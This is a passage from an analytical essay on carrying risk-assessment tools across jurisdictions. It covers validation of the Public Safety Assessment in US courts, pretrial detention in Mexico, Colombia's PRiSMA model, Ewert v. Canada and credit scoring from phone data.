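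A risk score can rank defendants well in a court where many miss hearings, or poorly in one where most attend. Among the other validations that Skog and Lacoe collected, the AUC for missed hearings ran from 0.60 in Harris County, Texas, to 0.73 in Los Angeles. Yet only 46% of defendants in Los Angeles came to all their hearings, compared with 85% in Kentucky, where the AUC was 0.65. The Kentucky figures come from DeMichele (2020), *Public safety assessment*, a statewide study of 164,597 cases, which describes the tool's accuracy as in line with what the field generally accepts. Severson and colleagues, however, give that study's AUCs as 0.67 to 0.70.

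The AUC values the field accepts are fairly modest, since random ranking would give 0.5. The verbal labels are also unreliable. Severson and Ferguson call an AUC between 0.64 and 0.70 "good", while the later New Mexico report calls the same range "fair", and both attribute their scale to the same 2013 guide. A county official who reads only the label could think the tool had become worse.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

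Some of the differences between courts are probably real. In New Mexico's First District, 65.0% of defendants came to court, compared with 78.9% in the Thirteenth, which is part of the same state court system. The PSA ranked people about equally well in both districts, with AUCs of 0.704 and 0.700. The average score was somewhat higher in the First District, at 3.15 compared with 2.66. The rate of missed hearings rises by about eight percentage points with each score group, so the higher scores would explain roughly four of the fourteen percentage points between the districts. The rest must come from something the PSA doesn't record, such as distance, the number of hearings or the court's practices.

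Courts also differ in how they count missed hearings. Multnomah County includes one only if the judge issues a warrant, so absences that the judge lets pass are not counted. San Francisco also relies on warrants, but Skog and Lacoe included those that the court later recalled, because the data didn't show why they were recalled. In Harris County, the appearance rate for the same defendants and hearings is 81% if a missed hearing must involve both a warrant and the forfeiture of a bond, and 73% if a warrant alone is enough.

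The studies also cover different kinds of cases. Both New Mexico reports include only felonies, while the Multnomah County and San Francisco studies include misdemeanors. In Multnomah County, the PSA did poorly at ranking felony defendants by risk, with an AUC of 0.587, compared with 0.631 for misdemeanor defendants. Lovins and Magnuson suspect this is because felony cases last longer, which gives people more chances to miss a court date. But the PSA did better on New Mexico's felonies than on either kind of case in Multnomah County, so the seriousness of the charge can't be the whole explanation.

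The rates also depend on how long defendants spend in the community before their case ends. The median was 50 days in the Bernalillo sample and 144 days in San Francisco. San Francisco also detains fewer people before trial than many other places, so its released group probably includes defendants whom a stricter court would have kept in jail, another instance of the selective labels problem. The people San Francisco detained for the whole pretrial period had an average missed-hearing score of 3.60, compared with 2.74 for those it released.

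The studies also leave out many cases. Multnomah County completed 34,920 assessments in two and a half years, but the study kept only closed cases and one assessment per person. Closed cases may be shorter and simpler than open ones, although Skog and Lacoe found that adding open cases in San Francisco didn't change their results. In New Mexico, the researchers started with 53,268 cases and could use a fifth of them. Jail release logs were missing for at least 40.5% of cases, and many of the other logs were handwritten or badly scanned. Only two of six districts had records good enough to test. Even there, a summary table lists just 83.4% of the sample as released before trial. If the rest were in jail, they could hardly miss a hearing, so the rate of missed hearings among released defendants would be higher than reported.

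San Francisco's test of the PSA before adoption gave misleading results. A 2016 study scored 15,876 old cases and found that 84% of people in group 1 had attended all their hearings. After adoption, the figure was 66%. The earlier study used only local files, which leave out convictions and missed hearings in other counties, and Skog and Lacoe suggest that this explains some of the difference. But incomplete files should have had the opposite effect, because they put people with long records elsewhere into the low-risk groups and lower those groups' attendance rates. Something else must have changed, such as the court, the people it released or how it recorded absences.

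### Do the nine facts matter equally everywhere?

A total score can rank people well in two courts for different reasons. The missed-hearing score gives up to four points for hearings missed in the past two years and only one for older absences. In Bernalillo County, recent absences were the most informative of the four facts it uses. When Severson and colleagues ran a similar analysis in the other two districts, older absences were the most informative and recent ones were among the least. In San Francisco, a pending charge added no information once the other three facts were known.

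Age is even less consistent. The PSA gives anyone aged 22 or younger two points toward a new arrest, but two studies in Bernalillo County found practically no relation between youth and new arrests. Severson and Ferguson advise the courts to study this further and then change the points, move the age limit or drop the item. In San Francisco, young people also had about the same arrest rate as everyone else, but they had a higher rate than older people with similar records. A court there that dropped the item after looking only at the overall rates would lose useful information.

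The score can also mean different things for different groups within one court. In San Francisco, 49% of Black defendants in group 4 came to every hearing, compared with 32% of white defendants. The score therefore overstated the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones, even though it ranked people about equally well within each racial group. DeMichele also found that race affected what the missed-hearing score meant in Kentucky, but concluded that the differences did not lead to disparate impact. Severson and Ferguson found no significant racial differences of this kind in Bernalillo County. A study of Fulton County, Georgia, summarized by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, found no evidence that the PSA made racial bias worse.

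Nobody can say whether the two New Mexico districts resemble San Francisco or Albuquerque in this respect, because their records lack race or ethnicity for 64.6% of the sample and list only 78 people as Black. Multnomah County has better records, but too few Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander defendants for a separate test.

### The violence flag

The violence flag is the weakest part of the PSA. In Multnomah County, 10.1% of flagged people had a new arrest for violence, compared with 5.8% of the others, so the flag marks a riskier group. But only 485 of the 7,077 people were flagged. These figures imply that about 49 of the roughly 430 people with a new violent arrest had been flagged, or 11%, compared with 7% of people without such an arrest. The AUC of a yes-or-no flag is one half plus half the difference between those two shares, which comes to 0.524, barely better than the 0.5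 expected by chance.

County officials had expected something like this based on results from other places. They calculated the flag to test it but left it out of the report that judges receive, and Lovins and Magnuson recommend that they continue to do so.

The flag did slightly better elsewhere, with an AUC of about 0.57 in both Bernalillo County and San Francisco and 0.584 in the two New Mexico districts. It is weak partly because it reduces several points to a yes or no. When Skog and Lacoe used the points themselves, the AUC in San Francisco was 0.66. New violent charges are also hard to predict because they are rare, and only about 5% of the Bernalillo sample had one.

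Courts also define violence differently. In Multnomah County, a group of judges, lawyers, victims' advocates and community representatives wrote a local list of violent offenses that includes hazing and first-degree burglary. San Francisco used a PSA list that counts misdemeanor battery, which California's penal code does not class as violent. Of the people with a flag, 36% had a new violent arrest in San Francisco and 8.7% in Bernalillo County. These rates don't show how much more violence there was in San Francisco.

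### The same score and a different order

A court uses a grid, usually called a matrix or a decision-making framework, to turn the two group numbers into a recommendation. The PSA's formula is national, but local officials write the grid according to their budget and the risk they are willing to accept. In an example from Skog and Lacoe, two courts both put a defendant's chance of a new arrest at just under 50%, but one recommends release under intensive supervision and the other recommends no release.

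Judges in Multnomah County use the PSA to decide how closely to monitor people they have already chosen to release, not whether to detain them. Its recommendations range from no reporting to a weekly phone call with perhaps one visit a month. A shoplifter's score alone can't lead to a recommendation of jail.

Bernalillo County's grid puts him on the third of four levels of supervision. For almost six years, judges read the recommendation "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions" beside the highest scores. In April 2023 officials renamed this category "PML 4", the highest level of supervision, because they had never meant the tool to recommend detention. The supervision stayed the same.

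San Francisco's grid recommends against release for some scores, and for certain charges regardless of score. Other charges raise the level of supervision by one step. The list of charges that lead to a recommendation against release started with 12 groups of offenses, and officials later added seven more. Together, these overrides changed the recommendation for 26% of the people the court released and 33% of those it detained throughout the pretrial period. Arnold Ventures has since replaced its model grid with one that has no "Release Not Recommended" category, but San Francisco kept the old grid.

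Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* (2018) that such grids contain crucial moral judgments but do not get proper public scrutiny. The history of Bernalillo County's label supports their argument. A validation study would not have detected the problem, because the change did not affect the formula or its accuracy.

Judges then decide whether to follow the recommendations. In San Francisco, they released people by the first arraignment in 70% of the cases where the grid recommended release, and kept people in custody in 73% of the cases where the grid recommended against it. In Bernalillo County, judges followed the recommended conditions in 79.2% of cases, imposed stricter ones in 12.0% and milder ones in 8.8%.

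### What judges did after the scores arrived

Courts often adopt a risk score along with other reforms, so it is hard to tell how much the score itself changes these decisions. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) warns against attributing changes in outcomes to the PSA alone when other policies changed too. For instance, Redcross, Henderson and colleagues' *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (2019) studied a set of policy changes in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, that included the PSA.

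Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) uses more than a million criminal cases to study a 2011 Kentucky law that made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Kentucky was using an earlier tool then and moved to the PSA in 2013. Judges changed the way they set bail considerably, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose. This fits Teubner's expectation that local practice will rework a foreign rule, except that in Kentucky the old practice mostly prevailed.

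Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized trial of the PSA score together with the county's own grid, which can separate their combined effect from everything else. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) reports that for two and a half years, half of the eligible defendants had a PSA report at their first court appearance in custody and the other half did not. From January 2020 the county provided reports for all eligible defendants. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School led the trial, and *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final report.

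*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the early data and found that the reports had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterward. It also found hints that judges became milder toward women and stricter toward men with high scores. A later analysis, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues), found that the reports did not significantly improve the accuracy of cash bail decisions, and that decisions made by the tool alone would generally have been worse.

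The Dane County results come from one court, with its own judges and grid, so the PSA may still change decisions elsewhere. But the results weaken the common inference that an accurate tool is therefore beneficial. A tool can rank defendants better than chance and still leave a court's decisions largely unchanged, because judges may already know most of the information it provides or may not act on it.

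### Old predictions after bail reform

Koepke and Robinson's best-known objection is about changes over time rather than differences between places. Developers fit a risk tool to records from an older bail system, in which many courts sent no reminders and offered little help with transport. A court that adopts the tool as part of a reform often introduces such help as well, which makes people more likely to return to court. The formula doesn't include this change, so it still predicts risk as if the old system were in place. Koepke and Robinson call the results "zombie predictions" and warn that they may systematically overestimate risk.

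If reminders prevented a third of missed hearings in every group, the rate in group 4 of the national sample would fall from 31% to about 21%, close to the old rate for group 3. The groups would stay in the same order. But unless officials rewrote the grid, the court would continue to supervise the shoplifter as strictly as before, even though the risk of a missed hearing had fallen.

When San Francisco's court held hearings online during the COVID-19 pandemic, the appearance rate among clients of the city's main pretrial program rose from 69% to 76% in a year. Some of the gain may be artificial, since the court may also have excused more absences and withheld more warrants. But easier attendance did not lower any defendant's score on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

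The usual reply is that the scores still rank defendants by risk, and the best evidence for this comes from Bernalillo County. An earlier study of cases there from June 2017 to March 2020 found an AUC of 0.64 for missed hearings. With cases up to June 2023, it was 0.664. But the share of defendants who missed a hearing rose from 19.7% before the pandemic to 29.7% during it and 33.5% afterward. Severson and Ferguson think the main reason was a March 2022 New Mexico Supreme Court order requiring status hearings for defendants who were not in custody, which gave them more chances to miss one. The county held 21 such hearings from 2017 to 2021 and 2,492 in 2022 and 2023.

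The later sample covers most of the same period as the earlier one, so the two AUCs were bound to be similar. The 33.5% covers only cases that opened in the last eight weeks of the study. In San Francisco, the AUC for missed hearings was also stable, at 0.61 before adoption and 0.63 after, but the AUC for new arrests fell from 0.69 to 0.62. The two San Francisco studies used different arrest records, which may explain some of that fall.

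The new rule in Bernalillo County also made old predictions too low, whereas Koepke and Robinson feared that reform would make them too high. Their underlying point still holds, because a court can change what every score means by changing its calendar, but the direction of the error depends on the reform.

How much this matters depends on what the court does with the score. Multnomah County mainly needs the PSA to rank people roughly correctly, so that the weekly phone calls go to those most likely to miss a hearing. A court that detains people above a certain level of risk also needs the rate to be right, and must check it again whenever its procedures change. All of this evidence comes from courts that share a national constitution and broadly similar criminal records, whereas a pretrial service in Mexico, for example, works under a different constitution and with different records.

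## What happens when criminal risk tools cross a national or cultural border?

Mexico imported the American model of pretrial services well before anyone there published a test of a risk score. Pretrial services began in the United States in the 1960s. Staff gather information for the judge's first decision on release, then supervise those released. In February 2011 the state of Morelos, just south of Mexico City, formally opened a pretrial services unit for adolescents. It was the first in Latin America, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Rethinking Justice in Mexico*. That organization helped build the unit, along with a Mexican nonprofit and a program of USAID, the American aid agency. Like similar units elsewhere in Mexico, it is called a *Unidad de Medidas Cautelares* (precautionary measures unit), or UMECA.

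### The service that Morelos built

*Unidad de Medidas Cautelares para Adolescentes de Morelos, México (UMECA)* (Aguilar, 2011) is an insider's account of the project that designed the unit. When the project's staff visited Morelos in June 2008, a new juvenile justice system had been running for a few months. To show that a young person might flee, prosecutors pointed only to the seriousness of the offense and the possible sentence. But the possible sentence was five years for any offense by someone over 16, so it hardly distinguished one defendant from another. If the police caught someone in the act, prosecutors had 36 hours to find better information. Public defenders lacked the money to look for any, and no agency was responsible for supervising people after release.

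The new unit's staff interview each adolescent after the arrest, verify the answers and assess the person's community ties and risks. They give their written opinion to both the prosecutor and the defender, who use it in their arguments before the judge. Aguilar writes that the project adapted the American model to Mexican law and to conditions in Morelos, starting with a study of how local courts worked. This would count as a receptive transplant in Berkowitz and colleagues' terms.

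Between February and October 2011 the unit supervised 84 adolescents, of whom 77 (92%) met their conditions, five broke them and two disappeared. Six of the seven who failed came from a region the unit didn't yet cover, so nobody had assessed them before the hearing. One of them had given the name and address of his employers' son. Assessment before the hearing may therefore have helped, if only by establishing where people lived. But the figures come from the project itself and have no comparison group. Prosecutors couldn't handle a report on every breach, so they had asked the unit to look into the reasons for each one before deciding whether to report it. A researcher who later used those reports as outcomes would be studying only the breaches that staff thought serious enough to report.

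Local procedure also affected whether a judge could use the information. In one case, the police found a teenage girl in a stolen car with drugs, her boyfriend and several other adults. The unit learned that she was on her school's honor roll, but the prosecutor objected that the wrong person had signed its report, and the judge ordered detention. A week later, after the right person had signed the same report, the judge allowed house arrest and let her go to school, and she met every condition.

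Prosecutors changed less than judges. Judges told Aguilar that they now based release decisions on the unit's information, but that prosecutors still requested detention in most of their cases, even for young people with strong ties to their community. The Open Society Justice Initiative's account suggests this was partly because officials knew that a frightened public and rival political parties could punish them for releasing the wrong person.

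### Predicting threats to witnesses

An American score would have covered only some of the risks that a judge in Morelos, Mexico, had to consider. *Towards an evidence-based pretrial risk assessment in Mexican juvenile offenders* (Monroy Vite, Fresán Orellana and colleagues, 2024) compares what counts as failure before trial in North America and Latin America. In North America, it usually means missing a hearing or committing another offense. In Latin America, it means missing a hearing, endangering a victim, a witness or the community, or interfering with the investigation, for instance by falsifying evidence.

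| Event before trial | Usual outcome in North American tools | Ground for restrictions in Latin America | Trace it is likely to leave in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hearing or flight | Yes | Yes | A court entry or a warrant |
| New offense | Yes | If it endangers the victim, a witness or the community | An arrest |
| Threat to a witness | Only if it leads to an arrest | Yes | Often none |
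| Hidden or falsified evidence | Only if it leads to an arrest | Yes | Often none |

Recalibration can change a tool's estimate of the risk of a missed hearing from 20% to 40%, but it can't turn that estimate into the risk that a defendant will threaten a witness. To predict threats, a developer needs records of them, and witnesses may be too frightened to report them.

The same fact can also lower one of the two risks and raise the other. Under the Morelos code that Aguilar quotes, a judge assessing flight risk must consider the defendant's home, family and work in the state, and how easily the defendant could leave or hide. A false or missing address creates a presumption that the defendant will flee. Suppose a young man has lived with his parents all his life, two doors from the only witness. His stable address makes flight less likely, but it also gives him easy access to the witness.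 A single total score would let the lower flight risk offset the higher risk to the witness, when the judge may want to release him and forbid him to contact the witness.

The inputs differ too. The code and the PSA share some factors, such as pending cases and earlier convictions, but the code adds the damage that the accused would have to repair, the possible sentence and whether the accused acted with three or more people. Monroy Vite and colleagues recommend that staff verify community ties through relatives, teachers or home visits. Multnomah County, Oregon, chose the PSA partly because it requires no interview, but a tool used that way in Morelos would leave out much of what a judge there has to consider.

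In a review concerning adolescents aged 12 to 17, Monroy Vite and colleagues also looked for a validated pretrial instrument and found none published in Mexico. Their search ran to June 2022 and covered 249 results from PubMed, Google Scholar and the search engine of Mexico's national university, plus the libraries of three legal organizations. The Morelos unit was one of the first in the country to use a risk instrument, but they describe the instrument's measurement properties as unknown and its effect on release and detention as even less clear. By contrast, more than 15 American states had introduced risk instruments for detaining juveniles.

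The researchers found no tool to evaluate, so they looked for existing scales they could use to build one. They chose five from a national survey of drug use among students, covering friends, parenting, family life, conflict between parents and children, and neighborhood safety. They then dropped the scale about friends because they found no relevant studies of it. Most studies of the other four had tested them on Mexican students or the general Mexican population, not on young people awaiting trial. Even if a scale reliably measures family conflict, it may not predict whether a teenager will appear in court.

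A state that wants to copy the Morelos unit has only the unit's procedures to go on, with no AUC or observed rates for the instrument. The review doesn't show that the instrument works badly, though. A government office could have tested a tool without releasing the results, and the search did not cover tools for adults.

### Crimes for which the judge has no choice

Even a well-tested risk score would make no difference for many adults accused of a crime in Mexico. Article 19 of the constitution, as amended by the *Decreto por el que se reforma el segundo párrafo del artículo 19* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2025), divides defendants into two groups.

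In ordinary cases in Mexico, a prosecutor may request detention only if milder measures wouldn't ensure that the accused comes to trial, the investigation can proceed, and the victim, witnesses and community are safe. A prosecutor may also request it if the accused is already being prosecuted for an intentional crime or has a past sentence for one. A pending charge that would add a few points to a PSA score can therefore be a legal ground for detention by itself in Mexico.

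The judge must order detention, even if no one requests it, for a long list of crimes that includes homicide, rape, kidnapping, extortion, burglary of a home, theft of freight, offenses involving fentanyl and activities connected with false tax receipts. Suppose two men with clean records and the same low score each steal a bicycle, one from the street and the other from inside a house. If the prosecutor charges the second man with burglary of a home, the judge must jail him regardless of his score, so the score could matter only for the first man.

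Mandatory pretrial detention conflicts with Mexico's international obligations. In two judgments, from November 2022 and January 2023, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that it violates the American Convention on Human Rights. The court ordered Mexico to replace it with detention that a judge justifies case by case. For a time, some Mexican courts moved toward case-by-case decisions. Mexico News Daily's *Ruling eliminates mandatory pretrial detention in 18 Mexican states* reports a 2023 decision by a regional body of federal judges. If a defendant in that region challenged mandatory detention, a court would suspend it. A judge could then choose an ankle monitor, house arrest, regular check-ins or jail, and a risk score might have helped with that choice.

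Congress then widened the list instead, through the Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se reforma el párrafo segundo del artículo 19* (2024), in force since January 1, 2025. The decree also requires public authorities to apply the rule literally and forbids any interpretation that would suspend or modify it. Three months later, the 2025 amendment added terrorism, illegal arms trafficking and certain acts by foreigners against national sovereignty to the list.

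The Supreme Court had still not resolved the conflict by mid-July 2026, Magaña (2026) writes in the opinion article *Prisión preventiva oficiosa*. More than fifty career judges were facing disciplinary proceedings over the content of their rulings, several of them because they had followed the Inter-American Court and declined to apply mandatory detention. A week earlier, the Supreme Court had announced that it would review the whole criminal justice system, with emphasis on people in pretrial detention (Vicenteño, 2026, *La Corte revisa Sistema de Justicia Penal*). In August, a criminal lawyer warned that Mexico's failure to comply could bring international sanctions (Pulso Diario San Luis, 2026, *México recibiría sanción de la OEA*). Given the disciplinary proceedings against judges, one who released someone accused of a listed crime because of a low risk score would be taking a professional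 risk.

Mandatory detention also prevents courts from gathering the evidence that a future tool would need. This is the most severe form of the selective labels problem, because people accused of a listed crime have no chance of release. If the Supreme Court abolished the rule, judges would have to assess the people about whom they have the least information. An American tool could score each of them, but Mexican records would offer almost no way to check the scores. The few useful records would cover people released after the 2023 decision, who had challenged their detention and may not resemble the rest.

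### Colombia's own model

Colombia's national prosecution service, the Fiscalía General de la Nación, tried to avoid the problems of an imported formula by building a model from its own records. The model, PRiSMA, is meant to help prosecutors decide when to ask a judge for detention. *Herramienta PRiSMA*, an undated set of slides with data up to March 2019, describes the model.

A Colombian law of 2004 gives prosecutors three grounds for such a request: making sure the accused comes to court and serves any sentence, preventing obstruction of justice, and protecting victims and the community from further crime. PRiSMA predicts only reoffending, but the prosecution service says that prosecutors rely on the third ground for most offenses. The model therefore fits their practice better than a score predicting missed hearings would, but an accused person with a low score may still be likely to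 flee or frighten a witness.

The model uses gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Its inputs are the person's characteristics, current offense, and earlier offenses, arrests, pretrial measures and time in prison. It estimates separate probabilities for any reoffending, property crime, violent crime and other offenses. The slides use cases from 2012 to 2017 to compare the tenth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk of any new offense and the tenth with the highest.

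| | Lowest-risk tenth | Highest-risk tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 13% | 86% |
| Reoffended within two years, if not detained | 3.6% | 65.2% |
| Average number of earlier arrests | 0.43 | 6.43 |
| Average number of earlier charges | 0.02 | 2.75 |
| Prosecutor requested a pretrial measure | 36.7% | 45.7% |
| Judge ordered jail, when asked for a measure | 57.0% | 71.1% |

The model separates the lowest-risk and highest-risk tenths of defendants much more clearly than prosecutors and judges did. Multiplying the last two rows shows that about 21% of the lowest-risk tenth went to jail, compared with 32% of the highest-risk tenth. This is the best argument for PRiSMA, since Colombia was using scarce prison places for many people who seemed unlikely to reoffend. The prosecution service adds that a standard profile would give every hearing the same information about a defendant's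 record, making similar cases more likely to be treated alike.

The probabilities are less convincing than the ranking, because both predicted risks are well above the observed rates. Selective labels may explain part of the gap, since the observed rates leave out the people whom judges jailed. But when a prosecutor tells a judge that a defendant has an 86% risk, the outcomes of released defendants don't support that figure. The slides include no AUC, so it is also unclear how well the model ranks the large group in the middle, where the decisions are probably hardest.

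The prosecution service then estimated how using the model could have changed crime and detention. In 2018 judges jailed 24,332 people before trial, and the model predicted 23,786 crimes by the defendants who remained free. If judges had instead jailed the 24,332 people with the highest scores, all above 0.62, the predicted number would have been 17,876, or 25% lower. Alternatively, judges could have jailed 36% fewer people, or nearly 9,000 fewer, with the same number of predicted crimes.

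These results come from a simulation that assumes prosecutors and judges follow the scores perfectly, which judges in Kentucky and Dane County didn't do with American tools. The simulation also relies on the model's own predictions for people who were in jail and had no chance to reoffend. It counts only new crimes, so if a judge jailed a low-scoring man because he had threatened a witness, the simulation would release him and count his detention as a mistake.

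Building a model domestically doesn't remove the weaknesses of police data either. The highest-risk tenth had more than six earlier arrests on average but fewer than three earlier charges, so many of the arrests that raised their scores apparently led to no charge. The PSA mostly counts convictions and missed hearings, which at least require a court decision. Using arrests is harder to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, because a person can't easily disprove an accusation that no prosecutor pursued.

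The slides describe a pilot in which ten prosecutors in Bogotá, Medellín, Cartagena, Ibagué and Popayán could download a defendant's profile from the case system and use it in the detention hearing. This design gives the score to the prosecutors, who ask for detention, whereas in Morelos both sides receive the unit's opinion. Unless prosecutors had to share every profile, defenders might see high scores more often than low ones. Validating the model wouldn't detect this, because it would test all the scores, not just those that reached a judge.

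### Ewert v. Canada

A tool can also cross a cultural border within one country. In the Supreme Court of Canada case *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged the way the federal prison service assessed him. The Métis are one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. Ewert argued that developers had built and tested the service's tools on mostly non-Indigenous people, and that no research had confirmed that the tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners.

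The case concerned five tools. The Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) measures psychopathy, but prisons also use it to estimate the risk of reoffending. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide assess the risk of violent reoffending. The Static-99 estimates the probability of sexual and violent reoffending, and the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender rates the risk of sexual reoffending for use in treatment. The prison service had considered results from some of them when it set Ewert's security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole.

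Ewert first complained in April 2000. The service acknowledged that questions remained about the tools' validity for Indigenous prisoners and said it would get an independent opinion, but never did. It closed his complaint in 2005 because a review was under way. Courts then dismissed his first legal challenge as premature, partly because of that review. At the later trial, in 2015, there was no evidence that anyone had finished the review.

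The experts at trial disagreed. Stephen Hart, a psychologist who testified for Ewert, thought the tools were more likely than not to work differently, to some degree, for Indigenous people. He couldn't say how large the difference was, only that it could be anything from tolerable to profound. A 2013 study had suggested that the PCL-R did predict reoffending by Indigenous people, but Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, considered the tools valid and free of cultural bias. The trial judge mostly preferred Hart's evidence.

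The courts disagreed about what Ewert had to prove. Canadian law requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against him because he hadn't shown that the tools produced false results, or were likely to. The Supreme Court held instead that he had to show that the service had failed to take reasonable steps, and that he had done so. The service had known of the concerns since 2000 but had done nothing to check these five tools, even though research was feasible and it had already studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners.

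The government also argued that the duty covered only record-keeping, and that an actuarial score could be more or less predictive but not accurate or inaccurate. The majority replied that the service valued these tools because researchers can test them scientifically. Two of the nine judges disagreed on this part of the case. They thought the law required the service to keep correct records, including correct test scores, and that a prisoner should challenge particular decisions instead.

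The majority declared only that the prison service had breached its statutory duty, which is narrower than a finding that the tools were biased. All nine judges rejected Ewert's claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. His liberty and security claim failed because he hadn't proved that using the tools for Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the aim of predicting risk. His equality claim failed because the evidence showed a danger that the tools were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but not that they overestimated risk or led to harsher treatment. The declaration didn't cancel any decision about Ewert, and the court didn't restore the trial judge's order against using the tools on him.

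To keep using the five tools, the service would at least have to study whether and how much they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to change how it used the tools or stop using them for this group.

If such a study finds that a tool ranks Indigenous prisoners as accurately as it ranks others but overestimates their risk, the service could recalibrate it. If the tool ranks them barely better than chance, the service should stop using it for them. The study might also find that the tool underestimates their risk, a possibility the court raised because it would endanger the public. The PCL-R needs a further test that uses more than reoffending records, because a checklist can predict reoffending and still be wrong about who is a psychopath. Ewert objected to the diagnosis as well as to the prediction.

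Researchers would need to choose the outcome they measure as carefully as they check the scores. The court cited reports that Indigenous people in Canada are more likely than others to return to prison after losing parole. Researchers who counted every return as reoffending could treat a high score as confirmed when officials had sent the person back for breaking a parole condition. They would do better to count new convictions separately, although these also depend on whom the police arrest and prosecutors charge. The court was addressing this wider problem when it wrote that identical treatment can produce serious inequality, and that prison officials must stop assuming that treating everyone the same is fair.

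## Can credit scoring be carried from one country to another?

Kahn-Freund expected foreign rules to meet less resistance in trade than in criminal justice, so lending should be one of the easier fields for an imported decision tool. Lenders everywhere want to know whether an applicant will repay, but a bank can check only what other institutions have recorded, and those records vary widely between countries.

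### The institutions behind a score

A credit bureau collects lenders' reports on who borrowed, how much they owe and whether they paid on time. A scoring model estimates each person's risk from their file, whose contents depend on what lenders must report. *Psychometrics as a Tool to Improve Credit Information* (Arráiz, Bruhn and Stucchi, 2016) describes the system in Peru, where every financial institution that takes credit risk sends data to a public registry at the banking supervisor. Peru's private bureaus together cover all adults, whereas the average bureau in Latin America and the Caribbean covered only 39.3% at the time. But Peruvian scores for people who have never borrowed from a formal lender are based mostly on demographic information.

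Countries also differ in how long they keep bad credit records, and sometimes so do two databases in the same country. When a German case on this reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the public insolvency register kept the record of a discharge from debt for six months, but the credit agencies' code of conduct let them keep it for three years. A model that relies on older records would lose that input in a country that erases them sooner.

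The definition of default can change the numbers even more. Klinger, Khwaja and LaMonte (2013), in *Improving Credit Risk Analysis with Psychometrics in Peru*, followed 275 clients of a Peruvian microlender, of whom 35 (13%) fell at least 30 days behind on that lender's own loans. Among the 254 clients with registry data, 101 (40%) had fallen at least 30 days behind with some credit provider. The wider definition also includes people who are hardly bad risks, such as one researcher's wife, who would have counted as a bad borrower because of a disputed $5 fee on a canceled credit card.

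Repayment also depends on what a lender can do to someone who doesn't pay. In many developing countries borrowers have little collateral and courts enforce few debts, as Björkegren and Grissen (2017) point out in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*. Lenders there find other means, such as remotely switching off solar panels sold on credit when a household misses a payment. A model trained on borrowers who risked losing their wages or their house may overestimate how likely people with the same income who risk neither are to repay. A better credit file would not remove this concept shift.

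### A migrant with a blank file

Every immigrant to the United States starts with a blank credit history, whatever their age or experience at home, according to *Immigration and Credit in America* (Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins, 2025). If a nurse in Manila has paid a mortgage and two credit cards on time for fifteen years and then takes a job in Chicago, American lenders will find no file on her.

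Researchers found that immigrants' scores are 20 to 35 points higher on average than other people's as soon as they enter the American credit market. Yet immigrants wait longer for credit and have lower card limits for up to a decade, especially if they arrive later in life. They are also less likely to have car loans and mortgages. The scores cover only immigrants who obtained some credit, so they may overstate the creditworthiness of newcomers as a whole. Still, if good borrowers have low limits for ten years, lenders are probably missing useful information when they see a blank credit file.

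The nurse's Philippine score may not help American lenders predict whether the nurse will repay. To find out, a researcher would have to compare repayment among migrants with similar American credit files but different records at home. Public tests of this kind are hard to find. The nearest evidence is a study by the credit bureau TransUnion of millions of first-time borrowers in nine markets, including the United States, India and the Philippines. They generally repaid as well as established borrowers with similar scores, or better. This suggests that a short file is less alarming than it looks, but someone new to credit is in a different position from a migrant with fifteen years of credit history abroad.

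*FSL-BDP* (2026), a paper on credit models, notes that privacy and data-residency rules increasingly limit the movement of borrowers' data across borders. A lender can therefore find it easier to import a model fitted to millions of foreign borrowers than to get one applicant's credit history from abroad.

### Phone records in place of a credit file

Some lenders look for other evidence about people without credit files. Björkegren and Grissen studied a phone company in a South American country where only 34% of adults had a bank account but 89% of households had a mobile phone. The company moved 7,068 customers from prepaid plans to monthly bills, giving each customer about $30 of credit a month. It counted a customer as in default after 15 days, and 11% defaulted.

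The researchers turned each customer's earlier calls and texts into about 5,500 indicators, without using the content of any message. They measured, for example, how far someone traveled and whether their phone use followed a monthly cycle, which might indicate a salary. Because the company had deliberately accepted customers with good, bad and missing credit records, the selective labels problem affects this study less than most.

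| Model | AUC, same period | AUC, later period |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau data | 0.51–0.57 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Phone data, standard random forest | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Phone data, standard logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Phone data, random forest comparing people only within the same week | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The phone models predicted default better than the credit bureau's data and worked about as well for people with no credit file. If the company had accepted only the half of customers the bureau's data rated least risky, 9.7% of them would have defaulted, compared with 8.3% using the phone scores. But the two standard models lost much of their advantage when tested on later customers, because they had partly learned what was happening in particular weeks. A version that compared people only with others who joined in the same week performed less well at first but held up better. Björkegren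 and Grissen call the test on later customers a rough check because they had only one later period.

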